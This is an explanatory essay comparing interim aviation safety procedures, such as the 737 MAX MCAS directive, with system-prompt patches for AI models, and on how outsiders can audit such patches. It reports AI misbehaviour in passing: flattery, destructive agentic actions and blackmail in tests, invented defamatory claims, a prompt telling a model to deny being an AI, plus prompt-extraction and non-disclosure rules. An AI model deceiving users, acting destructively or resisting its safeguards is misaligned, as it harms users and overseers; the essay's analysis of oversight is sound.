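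Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, with the FAA's agreement. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee described the commercial pressure behind the programme in its final report of September 2020. Boeing had promised customers that pilots of the older 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. In a 2011 contract, it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two types interchangeably. The committee put the possible cost at nearly $400 million, though that figure appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. In 2013, a Boeing employee warned in a meeting summary that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact".

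In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it much more control over the aircraft. The FAA group that set training requirements did not learn of this until after the first crash. The group had already doubted that computer-based training would be enough for the MAX, but those doubts were about other new systems.

The first crash was Lion Air flight 610, which went down in the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times. The aircraft had developed the same fault the evening before, but that crew survived after a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, suggested cutting electric power to the stabiliser. The crew's written report left out the stall warning and their use of the cutoff switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

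Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about faulty sensor readings on 6 November, and the FAA made the procedure compulsory the next day, as AIN reported in *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018). The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) restated an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. Pilots had to control the nose with the column, flip two switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, and then turn a wheel by hand to adjust the stabiliser. The directive described the faulty reading and its effects but did not name MCAS.

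The FAA gave airlines three days to revise their manuals. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the version of the directive published that December, it estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft for one hour's labour, or $3,825 for the 45 affected aircraft on the US register. It called the directive interim action but set no date for a repair, writing only, "If final action is later identified, we might consider further rulemaking then."

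Boeing was working on new software by then, and the FAA had estimated in December 2018 that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, an average of one every few years. When the House committee examined the estimate a year later, its chair, Peter DeFazio, said the FAA had reached that figure by assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. The FAA allowed the MAX to keep flying because it judged that the directive would control the risk until the new software was ready.

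### The Ethiopian Airlines crew

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, four months after the directive, killing 157 people. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), it went down six minutes after takeoff. One of its angle-of-attack sensors had failed less than a minute into the flight. This set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column for the rest of the flight, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the wing flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down.

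The crew did much of what the directive required. Within about 40 seconds of the first MCAS command, they cut power to the stabiliser motor. But the stabiliser was still set well towards nose-down, and the engines were at takeoff power. As the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed, the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. After struggling for more than two minutes, the crew apparently restored electric power to raise the nose with the motor. They used the motor only briefly, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

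The directive included a note that pilots could use the electric motor to relieve the force on the column before cutting power to the motor. That was probably the most important step on this flight, but the note presented it as optional and did not warn that the wheel might become impossible to turn.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their final report of December 2022. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by reducing engine power and making better use of the electric trim. Its French counterpart, the BEA, also thought the Ethiopian investigators paid too little attention in their report to the crew's actions and to how the two pilots worked together.

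These views can be reconciled. In 2019 the NTSB had itself criticised Boeing's safety assessment for failing to consider how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots' responses. Performing the procedure well might have saved the aircraft, but a safety measure also has to work for crews who are confused and make mistakes, and the FAA's own estimate assumed that some crews would fail.

After regulators around the world grounded the MAX, the FAA determined that "final corrective action is necessary" and proposed a new directive. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), issued in November 2020, replaced the 2018 directive and required new flight-control software, wiring changes and revised procedures. The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and can no longer repeatedly push the nose down because of a single faulty reading. Pilots still have emergency procedures,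 but they no longer have to compensate for the original design.

Some of the repairs are still unfinished. The FAA's certification of the largest version, the MAX 10, in October 2026 triggered a deadline for further changes to the rest of the fleet, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. These changes include a system for handling wrong angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence false warnings. US-registered MAX aircraft must have them by 20 October 2029 to keep flying, and federal law requires the manufacturer to pay, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026).

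### Procedures that have held so far

In 2015, the FAA ordered airlines to switch the Boeing 787's electrical power off and on again at least every 120 days. Boeing had found in laboratory tests that a counter in the software controlling the generators would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. If all four main generators had started up together, they could all shut down at once, even in flight. The 248-day limit is consistent with a counter that goes up by one every hundredth of a second and overflows at 2^31, which takes about 248.6 days.

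The FAA called this an interim action while Boeing developed new software. The workaround was easy to follow because maintenance staff could do it on the ground at a convenient time, and a crew that was weeks late would still be well within the limit. In 2016, the FAA issued a similar order because the 787's three flight-control modules might all reset at once after 22 days of continuous power. Airlines had to restart the aircraft every 21 days, which left much less room for delay.

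People have to do more to follow the 737 MAX's limit on engine anti-ice. The system heats the engine inlet to prevent ice. Flight tests and analysis showed that using it for more than five minutes in dry air could, in certain conditions, overheat the inlet enough to break it. According to Fortune (2024), only the MAX has this problem, because its inlets are made of carbon composite instead of metal. Pieces of a broken inlet could damage the wing or smash a window. In 2018, a loose piece of engine housing from an older 737 broke a window and killed a passenger.

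In August 2023, the FAA gave airlines 15 days after its directive took effect to add the limit to their manuals. It estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft, the same as for the 2018 directive on MCAS. It also banned flights with an anti-ice valve locked open, because pilots could not then turn the heat off. No inlet had failed in service. The FAA said Boeing was developing a repair, but again set no date for it.

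Pilots have to notice that they have left the icing conditions and remember to turn the system off, which is easy to forget on a busy approach. But they have minutes rather than seconds to do it, they know what the limit is for, and turning the system off is simple. No failures have been reported since the procedure was introduced, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it works, because none had been reported before then either.

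In January 2024, Boeing said the redesign would take a year, but it was still unfinished 18 months later, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, called the engine inlet a delicate area because changing it could disturb the airflow into the engine. Boeing had asked the FAA to certify a new version, the MAX 7, with the old anti-ice system and the same instructions to pilots, which would have made an interim measure part of a newly approved aircraft. Boeing withdrew the request. The Air Current reported that Boeing still planned to have the repair ready for existing aircraft by the end of May 2026.

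On 3 August 2026, the FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 with a redesigned system that prevents the overheating. Boeing had a strong reason to finish the redesign because it could not sell the MAX 7 or MAX 10 without it. Older aircraft still need the new parts. In July, Aviación al Día (2026) reported that Boeing and regulators were still working out a schedule for airlines to install them during planned heavy maintenance. Pilots of aircraft without the new parts still depend on a temporary limit that is more than three years old.

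### The A320 software reversal

Regulators handled a fault in the Airbus A320 family differently. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 nosed down without a command from the pilots and briefly lost altitude. Airbus suspected a computer that controls the elevators, which tilt the nose up or down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. According to EASA, a software update had introduced the fault.

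On 28 November, in *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), EASA barred affected aircraft from flying after 29 November until airlines had replaced or modified their computers. The only exception allowed an aircraft still waiting for the change to make up to three flights, without passengers, to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The FAA (2026) issued a matching order, also on 28 November. ch-aviation (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft needed the change. Mechanics could restore the earlier software on newer aircraft in a few hours at most, but some older aircraft needed new hardware.

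EASA did not ask pilots to watch for the fault and correct it. In the worst case, the sudden movement could have overloaded the aircraft's structure before a pilot had time to react. Airlines could also fix the problem quickly by returning to an earlier version of the software that didn't have the fault. In July 2026, EASA replaced the emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which kept the ban on reinstalling the faulty version and also allowed airlines to use newer computers.

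Airlines can also force a rollback. In 2026, Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reported that operators were refusing to use Boeing's latest flight-management software because of a risk Boeing had identified in it. They could refuse only because they knew about the risk and could still get the earlier version.

### What separated the safe workarounds from the fatal ones

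| Fault | What people had to do | Time available | What they knew | Deadline for a repair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 cargo door | Check that the door was locked | Minutes before each departure | The placard explained the check, but the Paris handler couldn't read it | None until after the 1974 crash | 346 deaths |
| 737 MAX, MCAS | Recognise the fault, cut the power and adjust the stabiliser by hand | Seconds | The effects of a faulty sensor, but the directive did not name MCAS | None in the 2018 directive | 157 deaths after the directive |
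| 787 generators | Switch the power off and on | Up to 120 days | The cause and the limit | None in the 2015 directive | No known loss of all power in flight |
| 737 MAX engine anti-ice | Turn the system off in dry air | Five minutes | The cause and the limit | None in the 2023 directive | No failures reported when the FAA issued the directive |
| A320 control computer | Replace or modify the computer | Before the next passenger flight after the deadline | The faulty version | 29 November 2025 | Airlines removed the faulty version |

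The outcomes differed mainly because of time and workload. Restarting a 787 is a scheduled task that someone else can check later, but the Ethiopian crew had to diagnose a fault while several alarms sounded. The DC-10 shows that even plenty of time isn't enough if the person doing the check can't tell whether it has succeeded.

Knowing the reason for a procedure helps people apply it in situations it doesn't describe. Lion Air's pilots had no description of MCAS. The Ethiopian crew had received a warning about its effects, but needed to understand how speed and the stabiliser's position would affect the hand wheel. Knowing the reason also affects how urgently people treat a procedure. Airlines might have acted on the DC-10 wiring bulletin with more urgency if McDonnell Douglas had presented the problem as a danger instead of a cause of delays.

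The FAA set no repair deadline in its 2015 or 2023 directives either, so deadlines don't distinguish the procedures that worked from those that failed. But a deadline limits how many flights depend on people getting the procedure right. A procedure that fails once in 100,000 uses will probably work for a month at a small airline, but it will probably fail at least once over several years in a large fleet. Without a deadline, the regulator can't be sure that the repair will be made before the procedure fails.

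Making a procedure compulsory isn't enough either, since the MCAS directive was compulsory. Reporting reveals when a procedure is failing or when people have learned from a near miss how to survive. Because the first Lion Air crew's report was incomplete, the next crew didn't have this information. Mandatory reporting helps only if people record what happened in enough detail for others to use.

These cases are better evidence of why procedures fail than of how likely a new one is to fail. They can't show how often such workarounds fail, because the fatal cases became famous while most interim procedures attract no attention outside the industry.

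### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

Usage guidance is more like these procedures than a prompt patch is, because it relies on a person to compensate for the machine. A lawyer who checks every citation from a chatbot is roughly like the worker looking through the DC-10's window. The lawyer usually has hours to check, but seldom has training comparable to a pilot's or a second person sharing the task.

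Unlike a cockpit procedure, a prompt patch does not require the user to react in time. Models do follow instructions less reliably when the system prompt has dozens of rules or the conversation is very long, which are the closest equivalents to a pilot's workload. But a prompt patch is less independent of the flaw than even a poor cockpit procedure, because the model follows or breaks the patch using the same weights that hold the flaw, while a pilot is separate from the faulty software and can sometimes overrule it.

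Developers can change models much faster than manufacturers can change aircraft. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours. This makes it harder to justify leaving a serious flaw in place when a good earlier version exists, as one did for the A320. But speed doesn't help when the earlier version has the same flaw, as GPT-5.4 did with its goblins, or when the repair requires new training. Fast updates can also spread faults. A software update put the A320 fault into thousands of aircraft, and a prompt change can reach every user of a product within hours.

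Most flaws in models are also much less serious than the unsafe conditions for which the FAA issues directives. A chatbot's overuse of a stock phrase doesn't warrant a deadline and a formal investigation. Aviation's experience is more relevant to flaws that could lead to a death, such as failing to respond properly to someone who is suicidal, and to agents that can cause irreversible damage.

The ways a model can fail are also harder to list. Boeing could calculate when the 787's counter would overflow, and the FAA could choose an interval of less than half that time. Nobody can calculate a similar safety margin for Claude Haiku 4.5's arithmetic, which went from always wrong to always right when the question was phrased differently. A developer may not know which situations a patch has to cover, so testing the patch in known situations provides less assurance than testing the 787's counter.

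Finally, no regulator certifies a prompt patch before a developer relies on it. In aviation, the regulator approves changes to the flight manual, publishes its reasons and can forbid flights that don't comply. This system didn't prevent the second MAX crash, even though the FAA had estimated the risk, but it produced a public record of what the FAA knew, what it required and when. Investigators could compare that record with what the pilots faced. An AI developer can write, change and delete a patch without creating a record like this.

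## Can outsiders tell what has been patched and whether it works?

Outsiders can sometimes find a patch by reading a published or leaked system prompt, as journalists did with the goblin line in OpenAI's Codex prompt. They usually can't tell whether the patch works, because companies rarely publish how often a flaw appears with and without the instruction.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor would need to know the exact wording of the patch, the date it took effect and the fault it was meant to correct, as well as which models and products receive it and how often the fault appears in each with and without it. The dates matter because several changes can come close together, as three did in Claude Code in spring 2026.

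Companies have published parts of such a record. OpenAI published the goblin instruction and the story behind it, but no failure rates. Anthropic published failure rates for Claude Fable 5.1 with and without the claude.ai prompt, but not for individual lines of the prompt.

### What companies publish

*Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared eight leading developers in November 2025. Only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main chatbots. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

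Some of these companies are more open about their coding tools, as Willison has recorded in his notes on system prompts.

| Developer | Does it publish the chatbot's prompt? | Does it publish the coding tool's prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, with dates, but without the tool descriptions | No, as of June 2025, though users can capture it |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, for Codex |
| Google | No | Yes, for Gemini CLI |
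| xAI | Yes, but the public copy dates from November 2025 | The code of its tool, Grok Build, is public |

Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024 and is the best public record of prompt changes. It shows, for example, that on 19 November 2025 Anthropic added a line to the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that allows Claude to insist on respectful treatment when a user is insulting. The Opus 4.5 prompt has the same line. A reader can learn the wording, the date and the models, but has to guess whether the line repairs a fault, as Breunig did with older Claude prompts.

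Users can record Claude Code's prompt because the program runs on their own computers and sends the prompt to Anthropic from there. In 2025, a programmer released a tool that records it automatically. But a user who captures the prompt today can't see last month's version unless somebody saved it.

Models with public weights are easier for outsiders to check in one respect, because anyone can run them without a system prompt. But Meta and DeepSeek didn't disclose the prompts on their own hosted services, as the Future of Life Institute noted in an earlier edition, and those services are where most people would encounter a patch.

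### What publication caught at xAI, and what it missed

In February 2025, users of X noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He took the episode as proof that open prompts work, and in this case they did, because users could read what the running chatbot had received.

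In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its history. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* describes how the published prompts helped people notice, after Grok's antisemitic posts in July, that xAI had deleted a recently added line about politically incorrect claims.

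But xAI traced those posts to other lines, which had never appeared in the repository. Willison pointed out that xAI was copying its prompts there by hand, and recommended a system that would update the public copy whenever the company changed the live one. A repository updated by hand is least likely to reveal unauthorised changes, the kind that led xAI to create it, because someone who skips the company's review is unlikely to update the public copy.

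The repository has since fallen behind. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed updates to other repositories from that month, but the last update to the Grok prompts was dated 18 November 2025. xAI changed Grok's prompts several times in July 2025 alone, so it is unlikely to have left them unchanged for the ten months after that update. Readers of the public copy may therefore see patches that xAI has removed and miss ones it has added.

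Asking the chatbot for its prompt gives fresher information, but the answer may be wrong. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt and replied that it had instructions to refuse. Willison first took this as a retreat from openness, then added that a display bug might explain it. Rewording the request several times is a partial safeguard. When he extracted the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode, several approaches produced the same text, which would be unlikely if the text were made up.

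### How much the published prompts leave out

Leaks show that even Anthropic's archive covers only a small part of what Claude receives. Patsakis and colleagues gathered their 407 prompts from four public collections in June and July 2026. Anthropic had published 31 of them, and people had extracted or reconstructed the other 376. The researchers could compare the official prompt with a leaked one for five Claude models.

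| Model | Published words | Leaked words | Share of the published text found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

Most of the extra text is instructions for using tools, which made up 17.1% of the published words and 57.2% of the leaked ones. They account for roughly 11,000 of the 17,000 extra words. Safety policy made up 34.5% of the published text and only 8.9% of the leaked text, but the leaked prompts are so much longer that this still implies more words about safety, around 1,800 compared with 1,100. Anthropic may therefore be leaving some safety instructions out of the published prompts too.

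These figures are rough because they depend on the researchers' error-prone classifier. The omission still matters to anyone looking for patches, because Breunig found what looked like patches in Claude's tool instructions.

The last column of the table shows how many five-word sequences from the official prompt appear word for word in the leak. The match is good for four of the models, which suggests that those leaks are largely genuine. The match for Sonnet 4.6 is poor, and its leak may be incomplete or come from a different version. Even a perfect match would verify only the part that Anthropic had published. Nobody outside the company can confirm the other 17,000 words. In the collection as a whole, 341 of the 407 files have no near-duplicate in another source to check them against.

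Leaks are a particularly poor guide to how prompts change. Patsakis and colleagues counted the words added and removed between successive releases, so a replaced word counts twice.

| Series of prompts | Source | Average words added and removed per release | Average growth per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, 12 releases | Official | 1,319 | 362 |
| Claude Opus, 9 releases | Official | 1,424 | 585 |
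| Claude | Leaked | 15,049 | 2,878 |
| ChatGPT | Leaked | 9,632 | Not given |
| Grok | Leaked | 1,940 | Not given |

The leaked Claude prompts appear to change more than ten times as fast as the official ones. Some of this may be real change in the tool instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. But if one person captures a whole prompt and the next captures only half of it, the difference looks like an edit. Patsakis and colleagues treat the gap as a sign that the leaks are unstable, not as a record of what Anthropic did. An auditor relying only on leaks could easily misdate a patch.

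Many companies also try to prevent leaks. Of the 62 vendors, 35 (56%) had at least one of five kinds of defensive instruction in their prompts, such as a rule against disclosing the prompt or a rule to ignore commands hidden in web pages. Most of those 35 had only the non-disclosure rule. The researchers could still read the prompts, so that rule evidently doesn't work very well.

None of this shows how many of the instructions are patches, because the researchers sorted text by subject and a patch can concern any subject. Emphasis doesn't identify patches either. Of 4,725 lines with words like NEVER or IMPORTANT, 639 dealt with tools and only 56 with harmful content, and a developer may use capitals for an ordinary design rule as readily as for a patch.

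*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the prompts of 88 commercial products, taken from leaks and public releases, and marked each relevant instruction as protecting users or working against them. An AI model proposed the labels, trained annotators screened them, and three experts all had to agree before calling an instruction problematic. About 39% of the products had at least one problematic instruction. One prompt told the model never to say that it was an AI. Between 2024 and 2025, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, and the average number of protective instructions rose from 15.0 to 38.4.

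Lin and colleagues read this growth as increasing attention to users, but it could also mean that developers were patching more faults. They count "NEVER lie or make things up" as protective, but a company might add that line because its model often makes things up. Anthropic ranked first, with 62.3 protective instructions per product. That may reflect care, long prompts or many known weaknesses, and the text alone doesn't show which. Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposed the labels, although people reviewed them.

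### Detecting a change without seeing the prompt

An outsider who can't read the prompt can still look for its effects. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect that something has changed. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the most likely next tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these numbers. They do this repeatedly in two periods, average the numbers for each token, and measure how far the averages have moved.

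The numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, for instance because the provider handles requests in different batches. A permutation test accounts for this by mixing the replies from both periods, splitting them at random into two groups many times, and counting how often the random groups differ as much as the real periods did. If they rarely do, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

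Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models, some changed by only a single step of fine-tuning. Their method distinguished copies from originals with a score of 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two older methods scored 0.878 and 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, testing a model every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 and $146 for the older methods. But all the altered copies had different weights from the originals. The researchers expect the method to detect changes to a system prompt as well, but they did not test that in this experiment.

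They then monitored 189 model services from ten providers for over four months. At that testing frequency, a test that is wrong 5% of the time would raise more than 400 false alarms a year for each service, so they used a much stricter threshold. They found 37 suspected changes but could not confirm them or tell whether any was a patch. They had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, in June and July 2025, but xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

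Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, returned the numbers this method needs. The method also monitors only APIs, while many patches are in the prompts of apps. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs (2026)* gets around the first limitation with a method that needs only the model's text. It searches for inputs where a tiny change in the model noticeably alters the mix of answers, then sends those inputs repeatedly. This costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

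A similar comparison can test whether a product is using a particular prompt, which is the subject of *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin et al., 2025). Suppose an auditor has a leaked prompt for a shop's chatbot and knows which model it runs on. The auditor can give the model that prompt through the API, ask it and the chatbot the same questions many times, and compare the two sets of answers. A clear difference means that something doesn't match, though the cause could be a tool or a setting instead of the prompt. If the answers look alike, the leak is probably close to the real text, but it could still be missing a line about goblins if all the questions were about tax law.

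### Measuring whether the patch works

After detecting an instruction, an auditor still has to count failures to tell whether it works. If an auditor runs 300 conversations and never sees the fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a patch cuts a fault's rate from 2% to 1%, the auditor would need roughly 2,300 conversations with the patch and as many without it. The LessWrong test of goblins used ten runs per question, so it could reveal only very large effects.

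The auditor also needs to test the model without the patch, but an API test without a system prompt may still include some of the developer's instructions. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API without a system prompt, and it answered correctly. Training can't teach a model today's date, so OpenAI must have been adding text. Another user extracted what seems to be the rest of that text, including a setting for fairly short answers, though Willison could not confirm it. xAI's repository also contains text that the company adds to API requests for Grok.

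Outsiders can test a prompt by removing one line at a time, as Anthropic and xAI have done internally, only if they have the full prompt and can edit it. Codex meets both conditions, and OpenAI supplied the command that deletes the goblin lines. Long prompts are harder to test this way. If an auditor tests 100 lines and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive on each, about five harmless lines will look harmful by chance. Checking for interactions between lines would mean testing 4,950 pairs.

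Outsiders could avoid much of this work if published scores always came with the prompts used to produce them. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 does this well for harmful requests, so a reader can see which figure applies to which product. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported receiving the final model, a "railfree" version, and a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. This identifies the weights, but Codex adds its own instructions, so a reader also needs to know which instructions accompanied each test to tell whether a result includes the effect of a prompt patch.

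### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now work inside the companies, where they could in principle see the prompts and the test results together. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

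METR could probably use such access to examine prompt patches, but its work so far has had other aims. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted. If the same terms applied to a review of patches, the public might learn that an instruction works without seeing the instruction or the figures.

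In November, OpenAI announced similar pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The pilots cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An instruction telling a model not to give dangerous answers could count as a safeguard, but the detailed plans are about other work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or human control.

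The plan in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is more relevant to patches. Over six weeks, Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. They could usefully ask whether those tests use the same system prompt that customers get. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that.

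The terms are still looser than some earlier ones. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. Apollo Research, by contrast, has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

### What governments ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, according to a passage reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may see a prompt that the public does not. Under the passage, the report should also cover which principles the model should follow and which requests it should refuse, but it doesn't have to explain why the developer added a particular line or how the model behaves without it.

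A July 2025 US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models bought by federal agencies to be politically neutral, and vendors to be open about any ideological judgements built into them. A vendor can meet the second requirement by disclosing either its system prompt or other documents, such as specifications or evaluations, so the order does not guarantee that an agency will see the prompt. An instruction added to stop a model from inventing citations or deleting files would also fall outside the order's purpose.

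Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before releasing a product. The auditors would publish only whether a prompt had passed, which would address companies' worry that publishing the text helps attackers and competitors. Someone outside the company could then read the 17,000 words that Anthropic appears to leave out of its archive. But the auditors would assess what the developer tells the model to do. To find out whether a patch works, they would also have to run the model with and without it, and repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model or the rest of the prompt.

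## When is it honest to ship an instruction in place of a repair?

Whether a developer is being honest depends on what it leads people to believe, not on how well the instruction works. Critics accuse developers of concealing flaws, overstating how well they have fixed them, and leaving users to cope with whatever remains.

### Concealing the flaw

A prompt patch hides the symptom by which people would have noticed the flaw. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gives harmful answers far more often without the claude.ai prompt. A business that tries the app and then builds on the API gets the weaker behaviour unless it adds safeguards. Anthropic published its results with and without the prompt, so it did not conceal the difference. But a developer that did not disclose the difference could mislead the business without lying, because the developer's app would look fine.

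The Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) made a related accusation in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely described Holmen as a child murderer and included true details such as his home town, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. European law requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate. OpenAI has since updated ChatGPT to search the internet for information about people. The noyb lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli argues in the group's *AI hallucinations* that companies can't just "hide" false information from users while their systems still process it.

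If regulators accepted that argument, an instruction that stopped a model from repeating a false claim would not satisfy the law, because the weights behind the claim would not have changed. According to a news report on Youboox, noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model.

That would be hard to do reliably, because a model has no file on Holmen that an engineer could correct. According to heise online, a chatbot can make up a false claim that nobody ever stored, and the developer can block certain answers but can't delete the data afterwards. Fine-tuning might remove the claim for some wordings of the question and leave it for others. Blocking the answer would at least protect Holmen by keeping the claim from the next person who asks.

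Defenders of instructions can also argue that instructions are more open than retraining, because anyone can read and delete a sentence but nobody can read a change to billions of weights. If OpenAI had trained the goblins out of GPT-5.5 before releasing it, the public might never have heard of them. xAI even wrote in Grok's prompt that it was working on a fix to the model.

This advantage disappears if the developer keeps the prompt private, as most leading developers do with their chatbots. Some have a good reason to withhold the exact wording of a safety instruction, since the wording might help people get around it. They could still disclose that the flaw exists, which would probably give attackers little they couldn't discover by trying.

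### Overstating the fix

A prompt patch usually just makes a fault rarer, and only in some products, but people assume the fault is gone when a company says it has fixed it. An OpenAI employee called the new ChatGPT prompt of April 2025 an "antidote" to the model's flattery, but the company still had to replace the model.

The best defence of a hasty patch is that delay leaves users exposed to the flaw. ChatGPT was encouraging people's impulsive decisions that weekend, and OpenAI could not have measured the new prompt's effect properly without delaying the fix. A company in that position can honestly say that it has changed the prompt and doesn't yet know how much this helps. After a few weeks, it no longer has that excuse for not knowing, because it has had time to test the model with and without the instruction.

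Companies sometimes publish unflattering figures. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. The tests supplied the beginning of the model's response, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use, but readers can see that the problem had shrunk by about half and not disappeared. Anthropic also urged the organisations with early access not to run the model unmonitored.

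Developers can overstate the effect of retraining just as easily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's tests, but it misbehaved much more in situations unlike its training. If a company had claimed, based on those tests, to have eliminated blackmail, it would have misled people even without using an instruction.

Calling a patch temporary can also be an overstatement, because it implies that a repair is coming. Once the patch has reduced complaints, the developer has less reason to make the repair. xAI's note in Grok's prompt gave no date for the fix, and some 737 MAX pilots have now followed an interim limit for more than three years. A developer can fairly decline to give a date on the grounds that training is unpredictable and any date it promised would often be wrong, but it should then say so and explain what is holding up the repair.

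### Leaving users to cope

A company spends almost nothing to add a line telling people to check its chatbot's answers, but checking them takes every user time. Courts and regulators have begun to decide how much legal protection such a line gives the company.

A US court considered this question in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit (Tedone, 2026, *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us*). After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Walters sued in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

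The law professor Eric Goldman (2025) describes the court's three independent reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI had warned him repeatedly, he knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and the lawsuit he was asking about was more recent than the model's training data. Second, Walters failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn credit the result to the company's warnings to users and the red flags in Riehl's conversation.

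The ruling gives little support for relying on disclaimers. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the allegation was false, so the court didn't have to decide what happens when a reader sees the warning and believes the output anyway. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to show much about when developers are liable. The ruling also came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

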